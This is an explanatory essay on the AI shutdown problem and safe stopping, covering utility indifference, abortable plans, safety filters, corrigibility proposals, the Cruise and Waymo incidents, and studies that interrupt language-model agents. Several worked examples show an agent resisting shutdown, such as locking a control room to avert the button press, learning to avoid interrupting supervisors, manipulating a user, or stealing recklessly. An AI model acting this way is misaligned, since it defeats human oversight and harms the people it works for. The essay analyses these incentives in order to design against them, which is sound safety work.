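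*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects against what the user permitted, rather than against inaction. In its tests of 11 leading models on 201 office tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This standard requires people to state the limits of each task. For a wind-down, they would have to decide in advance what the agent may still change after the press.

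Overman and Bayati also had to make a judgment about harm when they tested their method on text-based adventure games in which doing nothing was not an option. They chose as the default whichever available action involved the fewest ethical violations, in categories that included harm, deception and stealing. A designer could choose the crane's default in the same way, but would first have to decide which ways of stopping do the least harm. That decision may depend on the values that low impact was meant to leave out.

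## Can safe stopping be built into the work, or left to people?

Designers have two ways to reduce what the shutdown goal, U_S, must cover. They can have the agent arrange its work so that stopping is nearly always harmless, which leaves little for U_S to cover after someone presses the button. Or they can let a person decide at shutdown how the agent should stop. Both approaches still require specifying which ways of stopping are safe, but some versions leave much less to specify.

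### Plans that people can cancel halfway

In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines people telling an AI to paint a car pink. The AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and do the painting. If people press an ordinary shutdown button, the AI switches off or suspends itself to disk, but the machines may carry on. An AI with an abort button would have designed the machines from the start so that a single instruction makes all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves. A plan is *abortable* if the unfinished work and the cancellation combined have very little effect on the world.

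The AI completes most of the steps needed to stop before anyone signals it to. It has little left to do after the signal, so a badly written U_S can cause harm for less time than it could during a wind-down of several hours.

Self-copying machines also show how thorough the preparation has to be. Suppose there are a million of them and each has a one-in-a-million chance of missing the abort instruction. On average, one survives. If the survivors double every hour, there are about a million again after twenty hours, and the AI that could have repeated the instruction is off. A safer design would make each machine destroy itself unless it receives a fresh permission from the AI every minute. Halting the AI would then stop the machines too, because the permissions would end. A copying error could still produce a machine that ignores the missing permission, but the AI would no longer have to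 reach every machine at the last moment. Holtman suggested something similar for the agent itself, with signed messages from an operations centre.

Alex Turner, one of the developers of attainable utility preservation, once proposed a related requirement for impact measures. He called a measure *shutdown-safe* if it penalises plans that would have a large impact if somebody disabled the agent partway through. He gave the example of juggling bombs, where a good juggler who completes the act leaves the world as it was, so a measure that looks only at completed plans would count the act as low-impact. Turner added that such plans are fragile even if nobody intends a shutdown, since one failed step can ruin them. He no longer endorses the list of requirements that included this one, but the problem in his example doesn't depend on that list.

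Yudkowsky lets the agent send one last instruction, whereas Turner's requirement assumes that the agent can do nothing more. A crane that lowers its load on command meets Yudkowsky's standard, but it meets Turner's only if it also has something like a brake that holds the load without power. Turner's standard is harder to meet, but it also covers power cuts, software crashes and cases where people press the halt button because they no longer trust the agent to wind down.

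### Why the care has to come before the press

An agent with ordinary utility indifference will not take this care unprompted, because by Theorem 6 it accepts no loss under its normal goal, U_N, to get a better shutdown. Suppose it can carry a load straight across a road in ten minutes, for a score of 100 under U_N, or around the road in fourteen, for 98. If it were shut down during three of the ten minutes on the direct route, the load would fall on traffic. On the longer route, a falling load would do no harm. The agent still takes the direct route because it scores higher under U_N.

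The designers could add a penalty for dangerous moments to U_N, but weighting it by the chance of a button press would give the agent a reason to prevent the press. Suppose a dropped load on the road counts as 1000, and there is a 1% chance that somebody presses the button during those three minutes. Multiplying the harm by the chance gives a penalty of 10, so the long route is worth 98 and the short route 90. But the agent can shrink the penalty by making a press less likely. If locking the control room for three minutes lowers its utility by 1, the short route is worth about 99, so the agent locks the door and takes the short route.

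To avoid this, the designers can score the agent on what would happen if it stopped at each step, however likely a stop is:

score = U_N − w × (the largest of h₁, h₂, …, h_n)

Here h_t is the harm that would follow if somebody disabled the agent after step t, and w is a fixed weight. With w at 0.01, the short route scores 90 with the door open and 89 with it locked, so the agent leaves the door alone and takes the long route, which scores 98. Causal indifference has a similar effect because it also makes the agent consider a press regardless of its real probability.

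This penalty still requires a measure of harm. An impact measure could supply one, and choosing a baseline is easier here than for a wind-down. The designers can compare the world after a halt with the world just before the agent began the lift, the baseline that worked best for the crane.

Some valuable work is dangerous to interrupt at almost any stage. Once a transplant surgeon has removed the old organ, the safest course is to finish the operation. A strict ban on dangerous midpoints would rule out the operation, and an abort plan wouldn't help because there is no safe earlier state to return to. A weighted penalty allows the operation if the result is valuable enough, but then people have to accept a period when they can't safely use the shutdown button.

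Thorstad argues that researchers' technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they reduce a system's performance. The tax on safe stopping will vary greatly with the task. The detour around the road lowers the score by 2 points out of 100, which most site managers would accept, while a ban on transplants would lead to deaths.

### A stopping routine written in advance

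Designers can also program the agent to follow a fixed routine after the signal instead of pursuing a goal. The agent then has no U_S to maximise, so it does not search for a strange outcome that happens to score well.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a version of this idea in 2016. Carey and Everitt describe it as a variant of utility indifference for agents that make many decisions in a row. When people interrupt the agent, it stops choosing its own actions and follows an *interruption policy* that somebody has given it. For a crane, the policy might be to lower the load onto the nearest clear ground and switch off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* points out that shutting down can itself be one of the actions that people impose.

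Orseau and Armstrong were mainly interested in what an agent learns from being interrupted. Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, give different results. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent receives a reward r, finds itself in a new state s′, and moves its estimate toward a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

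Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

The factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose crossing the road earns 10, turning back halfway earns 0, and the long route earns 6. People interrupt half of all crossings by making the crane turn back. Ignoring the discount, a Q-learning agent values the road at 10, because carrying on is the best action available there. A Sarsa agent learns from what actually happened, so it values the road at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It therefore takes the long route and has learned to avoid the place where people interrupt it. This does no harm here, but the same process could teach an agent to avoid a supervisor who interrupts it often.

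Orseau and Armstrong found that Q-learning does not pick up this bias. Sarsa does, but a small change removes it by making the agent learn from the action it would have chosen instead of the one people imposed. People must still let the agent finish some crossings, or it will never learn what they are worth.

However, an agent that learns this way values every route as if nobody will interrupt it, much as an agent with utility indifference behaves before anyone presses the button. The Q-learning agent still values the road at 10 even if the interruption policy would lower the load onto a car. The method relies on the interruption policy being safe wherever people might need to start it, and gives the agent no reason to stay where the policy is safe.

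### Checking for a way back before each action

Control engineers have a method that fills this gap. They write a *backup controller*, a simple routine that brings a machine to a safe state, and place a filter between the agent and the machine. The filter allows an action only if the backup controller would still work afterward. One common form has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts every state that the action might lead to, allowing for errors in the prediction.
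3. From each of these states, the filter simulates the backup controller. It checks that the machine would reach a known safe state within a set time, without passing through a forbidden state.
4. If every simulation succeeds, the filter lets the action through and stores the new route to safety.
5. If any simulation fails, the filter blocks the action, and the machine follows the route stored at the previous step.

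The filter allows only actions that leave the machine with a verified route to safety, so a machine that starts with such a route always has one. People can then trigger the backup controller at any moment. Suppose the crane's backup battery lasts six minutes. The filter lets the agent carry a load out from the stack until the trip back would take six minutes. It then blocks the next move outward unless another clear place to set the load down is within reach.

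This resembles Holtman's minimum requirement, under which the agent loses reward whenever a decent shutdown becomes impossible. But the filter can run on separate hardware and doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

Step 3 needs a set of known safe states as targets for the simulation. For a crane, one such state is "load on clear ground, brakes on, motors off". The machine must be able to stay in that state indefinitely without help, or reaching it would only postpone the danger.

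The set of safe states doesn't have to be complete. If engineers leave out a safe state, the agent does less useful work, but the guarantee still holds. So they can begin with a few states that everybody agrees are safe. Such a partial list is easier to write than U_S, which has to rank all endings and give its highest score to a harmless stop in whatever situation the agent is in.

For many tasks, even a partial list of safe states is hard to start. An agent halfway through paying a company's staff has no obvious safe state nearby, since stopping leaves some people unpaid and reversing the payments may leave others overdrawn. A list of forbidden states, unlike a list of safe ones, needs to be complete, because leaving out a single hazard can break the safety guarantee.

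The filter is also only as good as its predictions. If its model contains no ambulances, it will count a load left on the ground in front of a hospital entrance as safe. An ordinary machine runs into such gaps by accident, but an agent that maximises U_N has a reason to look for them, because an action the filter wrongly allows may score higher than any it rightly allows.

### What a person has to know to press the button

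Carey and Everitt leave the decision to stop with a person, and ask what must be true for that person to be safe. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Caution means that stopping the agent causes no expected loss. Vigilance means that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse for them. Their results on indifference also assumed these two conditions. *Obedience* means that P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request for shutdown and S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents are off. The agent must shut down whenever the person asks, even when they would not normally have asked.

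A vigilant person may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, and even someone who always asks counts as vigilant. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, summarizes the result as a guarantee that the system will not harm its overseer, meaning the overseer's expected utility does not fall below zero.

The proof divides the situations the person might face into those where stopping is better and those where it isn't. In the first group, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent complies, so the person gets the value of stopping. In the second, the person expects at least as much as stopping would have given them. Overall, the person does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would have been worth at least zero.

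Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, continuing is worth −30 to the person and stopping is worth 5. In the second, continuing is worth 40 and stopping is worth −5. The person asks for shutdown only in the first, so their expected utility is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5. Stopping in both would have had an expected utility of 0, so the agent is only just cautious enough.

Without caution, obedience and vigilance guarantee only that the person does no worse than if the agent shut down at the moment of decision, after everything it has already done. Suppose the agent is holding a beam over a busy road and is about to fix it in the wrong place. Shutting it down would drop the beam, which would be worth −1000, while letting it finish would be worth −400. A vigilant person lets it finish and still loses 400, even though the agent is obedient.

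Caution rules this out because it applies to the agent's whole policy, including the decision to lift the beam there. It therefore requires the same care during normal work as an abortable plan does. But caution is an average, so an agent can pass despite a rare disaster. If stopping is worth 20 on 99 days out of 100, because of work already done, and −1000 on the other day, the average is 9.8 and the agent passes.

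Carey and Everitt also prove that leaving the shutdown decision to a person protects that person if their values change, as long as they stay vigilant. Letting the agent decide does not offer this protection. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It still shuts down whenever the user would have been better off without it, judged by the user's original values. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour gives them an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 after a shutdown.

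This protection requires constant supervision, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge may be impractical. A person who knows more about what the agent will do next can stay vigilant with fewer requests. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could supply this knowledge by debating a plan's merits, or that designers could train the agent to explain the plan's consequences. For caution, they suggest impact penalties such as attainable utility preservation. They expect some existing methods to fall short because their theorem requires vigilance with certainty.

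Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises reward on the task subject to all three conditions. This makes the agent prepare for shutdown, because it is allowed to consider only policies that people can stop without an expected loss. The algorithm needs an approximation of the person's utility and a definition of S = 0. They say that pulling the plug on a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". They don't specify what a responsible handover would involve.

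### An agent that asks how to stop

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making correctability an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a system that aims only to keep a designated person or group, called the *principal*, able to guide, correct and control it. The system has no U_N or U_S. It carries out tasks and shuts down on request because following instructions is part of being under the principal's control.

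Potham and Harms include a set of short stories that could serve as training material, each labelled to show whether the AI behaves correctly. In one story labelled correct, the AI is painting the principal's car when the principal tells it to shut down. Stopping at once might spill paint, so the AI starts putting the brushes away and asks whether it should stop immediately or clean up first. The principal agrees to the cleanup, and the AI does it. In another story labelled correct, the principal orders the AI to switch off. The AI considers warning that it will be unable to help while it is off, but it is confident that the principal already knows this, so it shuts down without protest.

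The question about the paint lets a person choose between an instant halt and a wind-down at the time, when they know why they want the AI to stop. A separate halt button gives people the same choice, but from the question they also learn what an instant halt would spill. They can let the AI clean up if they are stopping it because of a scheduling mistake, or accept the mess if they think it is dangerous.

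Such an AI would also have a reason to prepare for shutdown, which an agent with ordinary utility indifference lacks. Potham and Harms want the AI's actions to be easy to reverse and abort, because the principal can't correct an action that can't be undone. In one of their stories, the AI closes an open refrigerator door because spoiled food can't be restored, while cold food can still be warmed later. The AI then tells the principal what it has done.

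Asking works best when the situation can wait a few minutes, as it can with wet brushes, but an overheating furnace may need action sooner. If nobody answers in time, the AI needs a default, which somebody has to choose. The AI in the story already has one, since it starts putting the brushes away before it has an answer. A suspicious operator would see this as a wind-down that began without permission.

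The principal also has to rely on the AI's description of the choice. An AI that has mistaken a gas main for a water pipe will ask whether it should finish closing a water valve. People who press the button because they doubt the AI's judgement would then be deciding with information from that same AI.

The AI protects people other than the principal only indirectly. In the stories, it removes an exposed nail partly because an injury to someone the principal cares about would be irreversible. But it also kills a burglar when the principal insists despite its warning that the act can't be undone, and Potham and Harms label this correct too. By the same logic, if the principal demanded an instant halt with a pedestrian under the beam, the AI would presumably warn the principal and then stop. The safety of the stop would depend on the principal's values as well as their knowledge.

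Nobody seems to have tested how well such an AI would handle these cases. Potham and Harms propose experiments on language models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, including tests of whether they comply with shutdown in varying contexts. But Wilbin reports, in notes to an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025, that essentially no empirical work had followed the theory. One of the proposed training methods relies on a mathematical measure of corrigibility, and Harms has withdrawn his original measure, which had a minus sign in front of a term for human values. He found that an agent could score well on it while ruining the world. The stories don't depend on that formula, but they describe the desired behaviour without showing that training would produce it.

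### Agents that have no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley's design also does without a separate shutdown goal. It responds to his own theorem, which Thorstad sets out. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses give up this assumption, but Thornley keeps it and instead removes the agent's preference about whether the button is pressed.

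Thornley calls the agent's whole run, up to shutdown, a *trajectory*. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Lacking a preference is weaker than finding two options equally good. A small bonus makes one of two equally good options better than the other, but no bonus, however large, makes this agent prefer a long run to a short one.

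Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind would compare plans length by length. Writing u_L for its score on runs of length L, it would choose the plan with the highest total of:

E[u_L | the run has length L; plan], added up over every possible length L

The total leaves out how likely each length is. If locking the control room lowers utility by 1 at every length and its only other effect is to make an early shutdown less likely, the agent leaves the door unlocked.

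Whether the last steps before shutdown are safe depends on the content of these scores. In the example of the two programs for heavy machinery, suppose the run either ends early or continues to completion. With the earlier scores, the totals are the same as under causal indifference, −900 for software A and 99 for software B, so the agent installs B, which has the safe stop. But if the designers scored short runs only by the work completed, A might get 10 and B 9.9, on top of 100 and 99 for the long run. The totals would then be 110 and 108.9, and the agent would install A. The designers no longer write a U_S, but they still have to put the same information about good and bad stops into the score for every run length at which a shutdown might happen.

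They also have to decide how much weight to give short runs. Thornley would set this weight in training by making the agent indifferent between chosen pairs of gambles. If short runs counted only 1/2,000 as much as long ones, A's total would be 99.5 and B's 99, so the agent would again leave out the safe stop.

A design that allows a wind-down must also specify when a run ends. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of the signal. A run in which the agent then spends ten minutes lowering a beam is as long as one in which it drops the beam at once, so the agent can prefer to lower it. But the agent would lack a preference only about when the signal arrives. During the wind-down, it could still have a reason to keep people from cutting the power.

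The designers could instead measure a run's length up to the moment the power goes off. Dropping the beam now and lowering it over ten minutes would then produce runs of different lengths, and an agent certain of both outcomes would choose between them at random. Thornley expects competent agents to think every length has some chance under every plan. That would help, because if the power goes off after ten minutes, the beam is better on the ground than in the air, so the agent would lower it. It would also give up nothing to stop people from cutting the power after five minutes. However, it would have no reason to switch itself off once the beam was down, because a longer run is no worse than a shorter one. This definition seems better for a long wind-down, provided people can cut the power themselves.

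Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents toward this pattern by lowering the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and they report that the method worked well. Thornley accepts that the resulting agents can be reckless. In his example, an agent earning money for its user would steal 2 dollars rather than earn 1 honestly, even though the theft makes an early shutdown almost certain and puts a later gain of 100 at risk. He replies that people can shut such an agent down, retrain it and try again. This is a reasonable answer for an agent that moves money, but a reckless crane may provoke its shutdown while a beam is in the air, and retraining it afterward would not help anyone injured by the falling beam.

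## What has stopping real machines and AI agents shown?

Engineers who build factory machines and driverless cars have already had to decide what counts as a safe stop. A widely used industrial standard describes how a machine comes to rest, but not where it should leave whatever it was carrying. Driverless cars need more than rules for coming to rest, because a stopped car may be blocking a road or resting on a person. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove toward the kerb with her underneath. The opposite failure happened there in December 2025, when cars run by Waymo, a unit of Alphabet, stood in the road during a power cut and held up an ambulance and a fire unit.

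These machines follow stopping routines that their makers built. None of them maximises a shutdown goal or searches for unexpected outcomes that score well, so the cases cannot show whether a capable maximiser would exploit a badly worded U_S. They do show how far skilled people got in describing a safe ending for one kind of machine in familiar surroundings, which is an easier version of writing U_S for a general-purpose agent.

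### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories, which the robot-arm maker Universal Robots describes on its reference page *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the controller brings the machine to rest in an orderly way, and then the power goes off. In a category 2 stop, the controller also brings the machine to rest, but the power stays on. According to a manual from the motor maker JVL, the standard treats category 0 as an uncontrolled stop and category 1 as a controlled one.

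The table applies the categories to the crane on the building site, which needs continuous control to hold its load.

| Category | How the movement ends | Power afterwards | The hanging load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine coasts or falls | Off from the start | Falls |
| 1 | The controller slows the machine | Off once the machine is still | Stops swinging, then falls |
| 2 | The controller slows the machine | On | Hangs for as long as the power lasts |

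None of the three categories requires the crane to lower its load to the ground. They specify only motion and power, which is enough for many machines. A conveyor belt that has stopped moving, for example, can no longer pull in anyone's hand. For the crane, engineers would have to add something physical, such as a brake that clamps when the power fails. The simple definition would then work, because the equipment had been designed to be safe when it is still and the power is off.

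The categories also differ in how much they depend on the controller. Cutting the power (category 0) works even if the controller is faulty, whereas a controlled stop relies on the controller until the machine has slowed down. Schneider Electric's product help page *Definitions* describes the controlled phase of a category 1 stop as "not safety-relevant", so an engineer showing that a machine is safe should not count on that phase. People who stop an AI agent because they distrust it face the same choice, and the equivalent of category 0 has the advantage of needing no cooperation from the agent.

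But cutting the power leaves other people to deal with the remaining danger. Schneider Electric warns users to ensure that no hazard can arise while a machine coasts down, to stay out of its working area until it has stopped, and to fit interlocks where people could get hurt. An installer can take these precautions for a machine bolted to a factory floor, but nobody can take them everywhere a general-purpose agent might be when the shutdown signal arrives.

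### What "minimal risk" means for a driverless car

A stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard, so the makers of automated vehicles cannot treat every stop as safe. When something goes wrong, a vehicle should reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, a term from SAE J3016, which defines the vocabulary of automated driving. The name is misleading, as Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). J3016 requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it, and it states that safety is outside its scope.

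A car stopped in its lane and a car stopped at the kerb may both meet this definition, so each company has to decide which stopped state is better in which situation. Similarly, dropping a load and lowering it both counted as shutdowns under the two-valued goal of Soares and colleagues. The definition is also about the risk of a crash, and much of the harm in San Francisco was of other kinds, such as dragging a person who was already under the car or blocking an ambulance.

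### The Cruise collision

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the rule its cars' software followed after a collision. A car would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car pulled over, because the rule was meant to reduce disruption as well as danger.

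On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed what followed from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Counting from that impact:

- At 0.23 seconds, the left front wheel ran over her.
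- At 1.78 seconds, the car came to a stop.
- At 1.83 seconds, it set off toward the side of the road with her underneath.
- At 3.8 seconds, the left front wheel began to spin, because her body was holding the car back.
- Within 5 seconds, remote staff in Arizona connected to the car, which was already pulling over.
- At 5.8 seconds, the software reacted to the slipping wheel by entering a restricted mode, and the car began to slow.
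- At 8.8 seconds, the car stopped for good.

It had dragged her about 20 feet. If it had stayed where it first stopped, it would have blocked a lane but would not have dragged her.

The rule depended on the software correctly identifying the kind of collision, but the software misclassified this one as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, had a poor view of the area right next to the car, and the software had lost track of the pedestrian shortly before the impact. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move. The technical report identified no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the case as one in which the parts worked as built but were not good enough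 for the situation.

A better goal would not have helped much here. Suppose designers assign −1000 to moving with a person underneath, −10 to blocking the lane until a recovery crew arrives, and −0.5 to standing still for half a minute while a remote operator checks. If p is the chance that somebody is under the car, moving at once has an expected score of −1000p. Waiting for the operator, and then moving only if the road is clear, has an expected score of −0.5 − 10p. Waiting is better whenever p is above about one in two thousand, and a car that has just hit something it cannot identify should rarely be that sure nobody is underneath. But if the software has classified the event as a side impact, it may put p close to zero, and moving at once then scores higher even under this goal.

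Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote help, and that it not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's technical report acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The press and the public had criticised Cruise for earlier incidents in which its cars stalled and blocked traffic, and Koopman speculates that this may be why the designers did not make the car wait.

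A much cruder rule ended the dragging early. According to the reports, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but the slipping wheel put it into the restricted mode. That check only had to register that the wheels were not moving the car as they should, so it did not depend on detecting the pedestrian. A similar check could be useful in any wind-down, halting the agent when its actions stop having the effects it predicted. Halting this way would suit a car at walking pace better than a crane with a load in the air.

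Even after the final stop, the safe action depended on information the car did not have. The pedestrian was still partly under it, with a tyre on at least one leg. Eight minutes after the impact, rescuers had to use the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed her.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and reported that, with its update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. In an earlier version of the same filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. The estimate took about three weeks of simulations and searches through old driving data. Designers are unlikely to see a case that rare in ordinary testing, and a shutdown goal for a general-purpose agent would have to cover many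 such cases.

The update repaired the case that had occurred, but people may disagree about what that case was. Cruise says the fault arises when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. Koopman concludes from Cruise's reports that the woman was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. If he is right, a repair aimed only at people lying on the ground would be too narrow.

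California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury, and Cruise had not disclosed the pull-over at a meeting the day after the crash. The order required Cruise to correct the deficiencies before returning to the road, but it did not define a safe response to a collision.

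### The Waymo cars in the power cut

Waymo's cars already did something close to what Koopman recommends. Waymo designed them to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may cross, and it stays where it is until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

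On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxis, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Over the day they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But from about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

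The rule depended on somebody answering promptly. That was a reasonable expectation for one car at one broken light, but a blackout puts out hundreds of lights at once. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that Waymo said at the hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help cars in its global fleet. That fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

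Such a system can fail quickly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 70 operators each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If each of 800 cars sends a request after every ten minutes of driving, about 76 requests arrive each minute and no car waits for a free operator. Now suppose a blackout shortens the interval to four minutes, although every car still follows the same rule correctly. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 200 requests a minute. The queue therefore grows until only about 560 cars are moving and sending 140 requests a minute, while the other 240 stand still.

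In the earlier example of a car that has hit something, waiting scored only −0.5 because an operator looked within half a minute. If nobody answers, waiting amounts to blocking the lane, which scores −10, and the car should move unless the chance of a person underneath is above one in a hundred. A stopping rule that involves asking a person therefore needs a second rule for when no answer comes, and the right second rule depends on why the car stopped. For example, pulling over without permission would usually have been sensible at a dark traffic light, but it was the mistake in the Cruise collision.

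CBS News gives a partly different explanation, reporting that the cars lost contact with their base because the cellular network failed. Hiring more staff would shorten a queue but would not help a car with no signal.

The city's own account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a street that a fire unit needed to reach a burning building. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for crews still on their way. In seven reported incidents, stationary cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

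Emergency responders had the best reason to move the cars but could not easily do so. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. At the burning building, the city had sent driverless-car companies two electronic messages to avoid the area, the first of them 11 minutes before a dispatcher phoned to have the car removed. The shutdown problem in theory has one set of programmers and one button, but on a city street the person who learns that a stopped machine is doing harm may be a paramedic with no authority over it.

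Suspending the service did not clear the roads either. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. To wind down the whole fleet, the company had instructed its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves, but some cars got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars before others, which is difficult when the company's system treats each car as independent. An AI agent with many subagents could have the same trouble if each subagent has its own safe stopping routine and nobody has planned the order in which they stop.

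Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there send fewer requests. The company wants them to cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the queues, but it also removes human checks from some crossings, where a wrong decision can injure somebody. In the article Cyprus Mail published, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, says the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. But Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that less human interference would make them safer. Riggs's point is a good one for cars at dark traffic lights, where the danger is familiar, but after the Cruise crash it is harder to accept for a car that has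 just hit something.

### Measuring a bad stop

California's Public Utilities Commission defines a stop that goes wrong, which it calls a *stoppage event*, as one where a driverless car stands for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area during the outage. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest by hand.

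The harm the stops did is hard to judge from this figure. Waymo points out that the total includes cars held up by traffic or by other drivers, and that the cars retrieved by hand include some that had parked out of the way. It also argues that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. But the total would leave out a car that blocked an ambulance for 90 seconds. The city identified 42 incidents from calls and staff reports, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but believes it missed many because its staff were busy with the emergency. CBS News reports that 63 cars stopped in intersections.

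The harm a stop causes depends mostly on where the car is and who needs to get past. City officials have asked for the location and duration of each stop to compare them with the locations of fire stations and transit routes, but could not get these details because Waymo treats them as confidential. A shutdown goal that penalised long stops would have the same weakness as the 120-second count. It would require information about other people's needs that the agent may not have and that perhaps nobody has collected.

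San Francisco wants the state to make companies prepare emergency plans, consult local agencies about them, test them in exercises and revise them as their fleets grow, rather than try to write a complete definition. Koopman, whose views also appear in the Cyprus Mail article, thinks regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the mayor called for statewide standards for driverless cars in major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars had contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations.

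Plans and exercises let people discover a bad stop and correct the rule before the next emergency. This approach depends on the machines staying correctable and on early failures being small enough to survive. Those assumptions are fair for taxis but less safe for a capable agent that pursues U_S for the first time after years of work.

### Interrupting language-model agents

AI agents built on language models can also leave work half-done. An agent reorganising a company's files may be stopped after it has deleted the old copies but before it has finished writing the new ones. How it responds depends on its training, its instructions and the software around it, not on an explicit U_S. Experiments on such agents can therefore show whether they cope with interruptions, but not how an agent with utility indifference would behave.

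Researchers have begun to interrupt them on purpose. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) used WebArena-Lite, a set of browsing tasks in which an agent's actions have lasting effects on the websites. While the agent was working, the experimenters had the user change the request in one of three ways:

- An *addition* gives the agent something more to do.
- A *revision* changes a detail of the request.
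- A *retraction* withdraws something the user had asked for.

Researchers checked the scenarios by hand. Using six language models, they compared interrupted runs with matching uninterrupted runs, which separates the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the task. The comparison also let them measure how the agents adapted afterwards and how much extra work the recovery took.

Interruptions caused problems for all kinds of agents in the study, including capable ones. The agents often kept acting on assumptions that the user's message had made outdated. They also left the website in a state that did not match the new request, or gave answers that did not fit it. Further messages from the user generally improved the success rate, though unevenly.

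The second of these failures matters most for a wind-down. If a user asks an agent to order twelve chairs and then withdraws the request, an agent that just stops may leave the chairs in the basket, where the next person to check out will buy them. To clean up, the agent has to remember what it changed, work out which changes served only the abandoned request, and reverse those. If agents find this difficult when the user explains how the request has changed, they will probably find it harder after a stop signal with no explanation, though the study did not test that.

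*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupted models while they were still reasoning about mathematics and programming tasks, some of which take several minutes. In one setting, the model ran out of time and had to answer from its reasoning so far. In the other, it received new information partway through. Each interruption came after a set fraction of the model's reasoning, because a fixed amount of reasoning would be early in one problem and late in another. Models often did substantially worse when they had to take in new information partway through.

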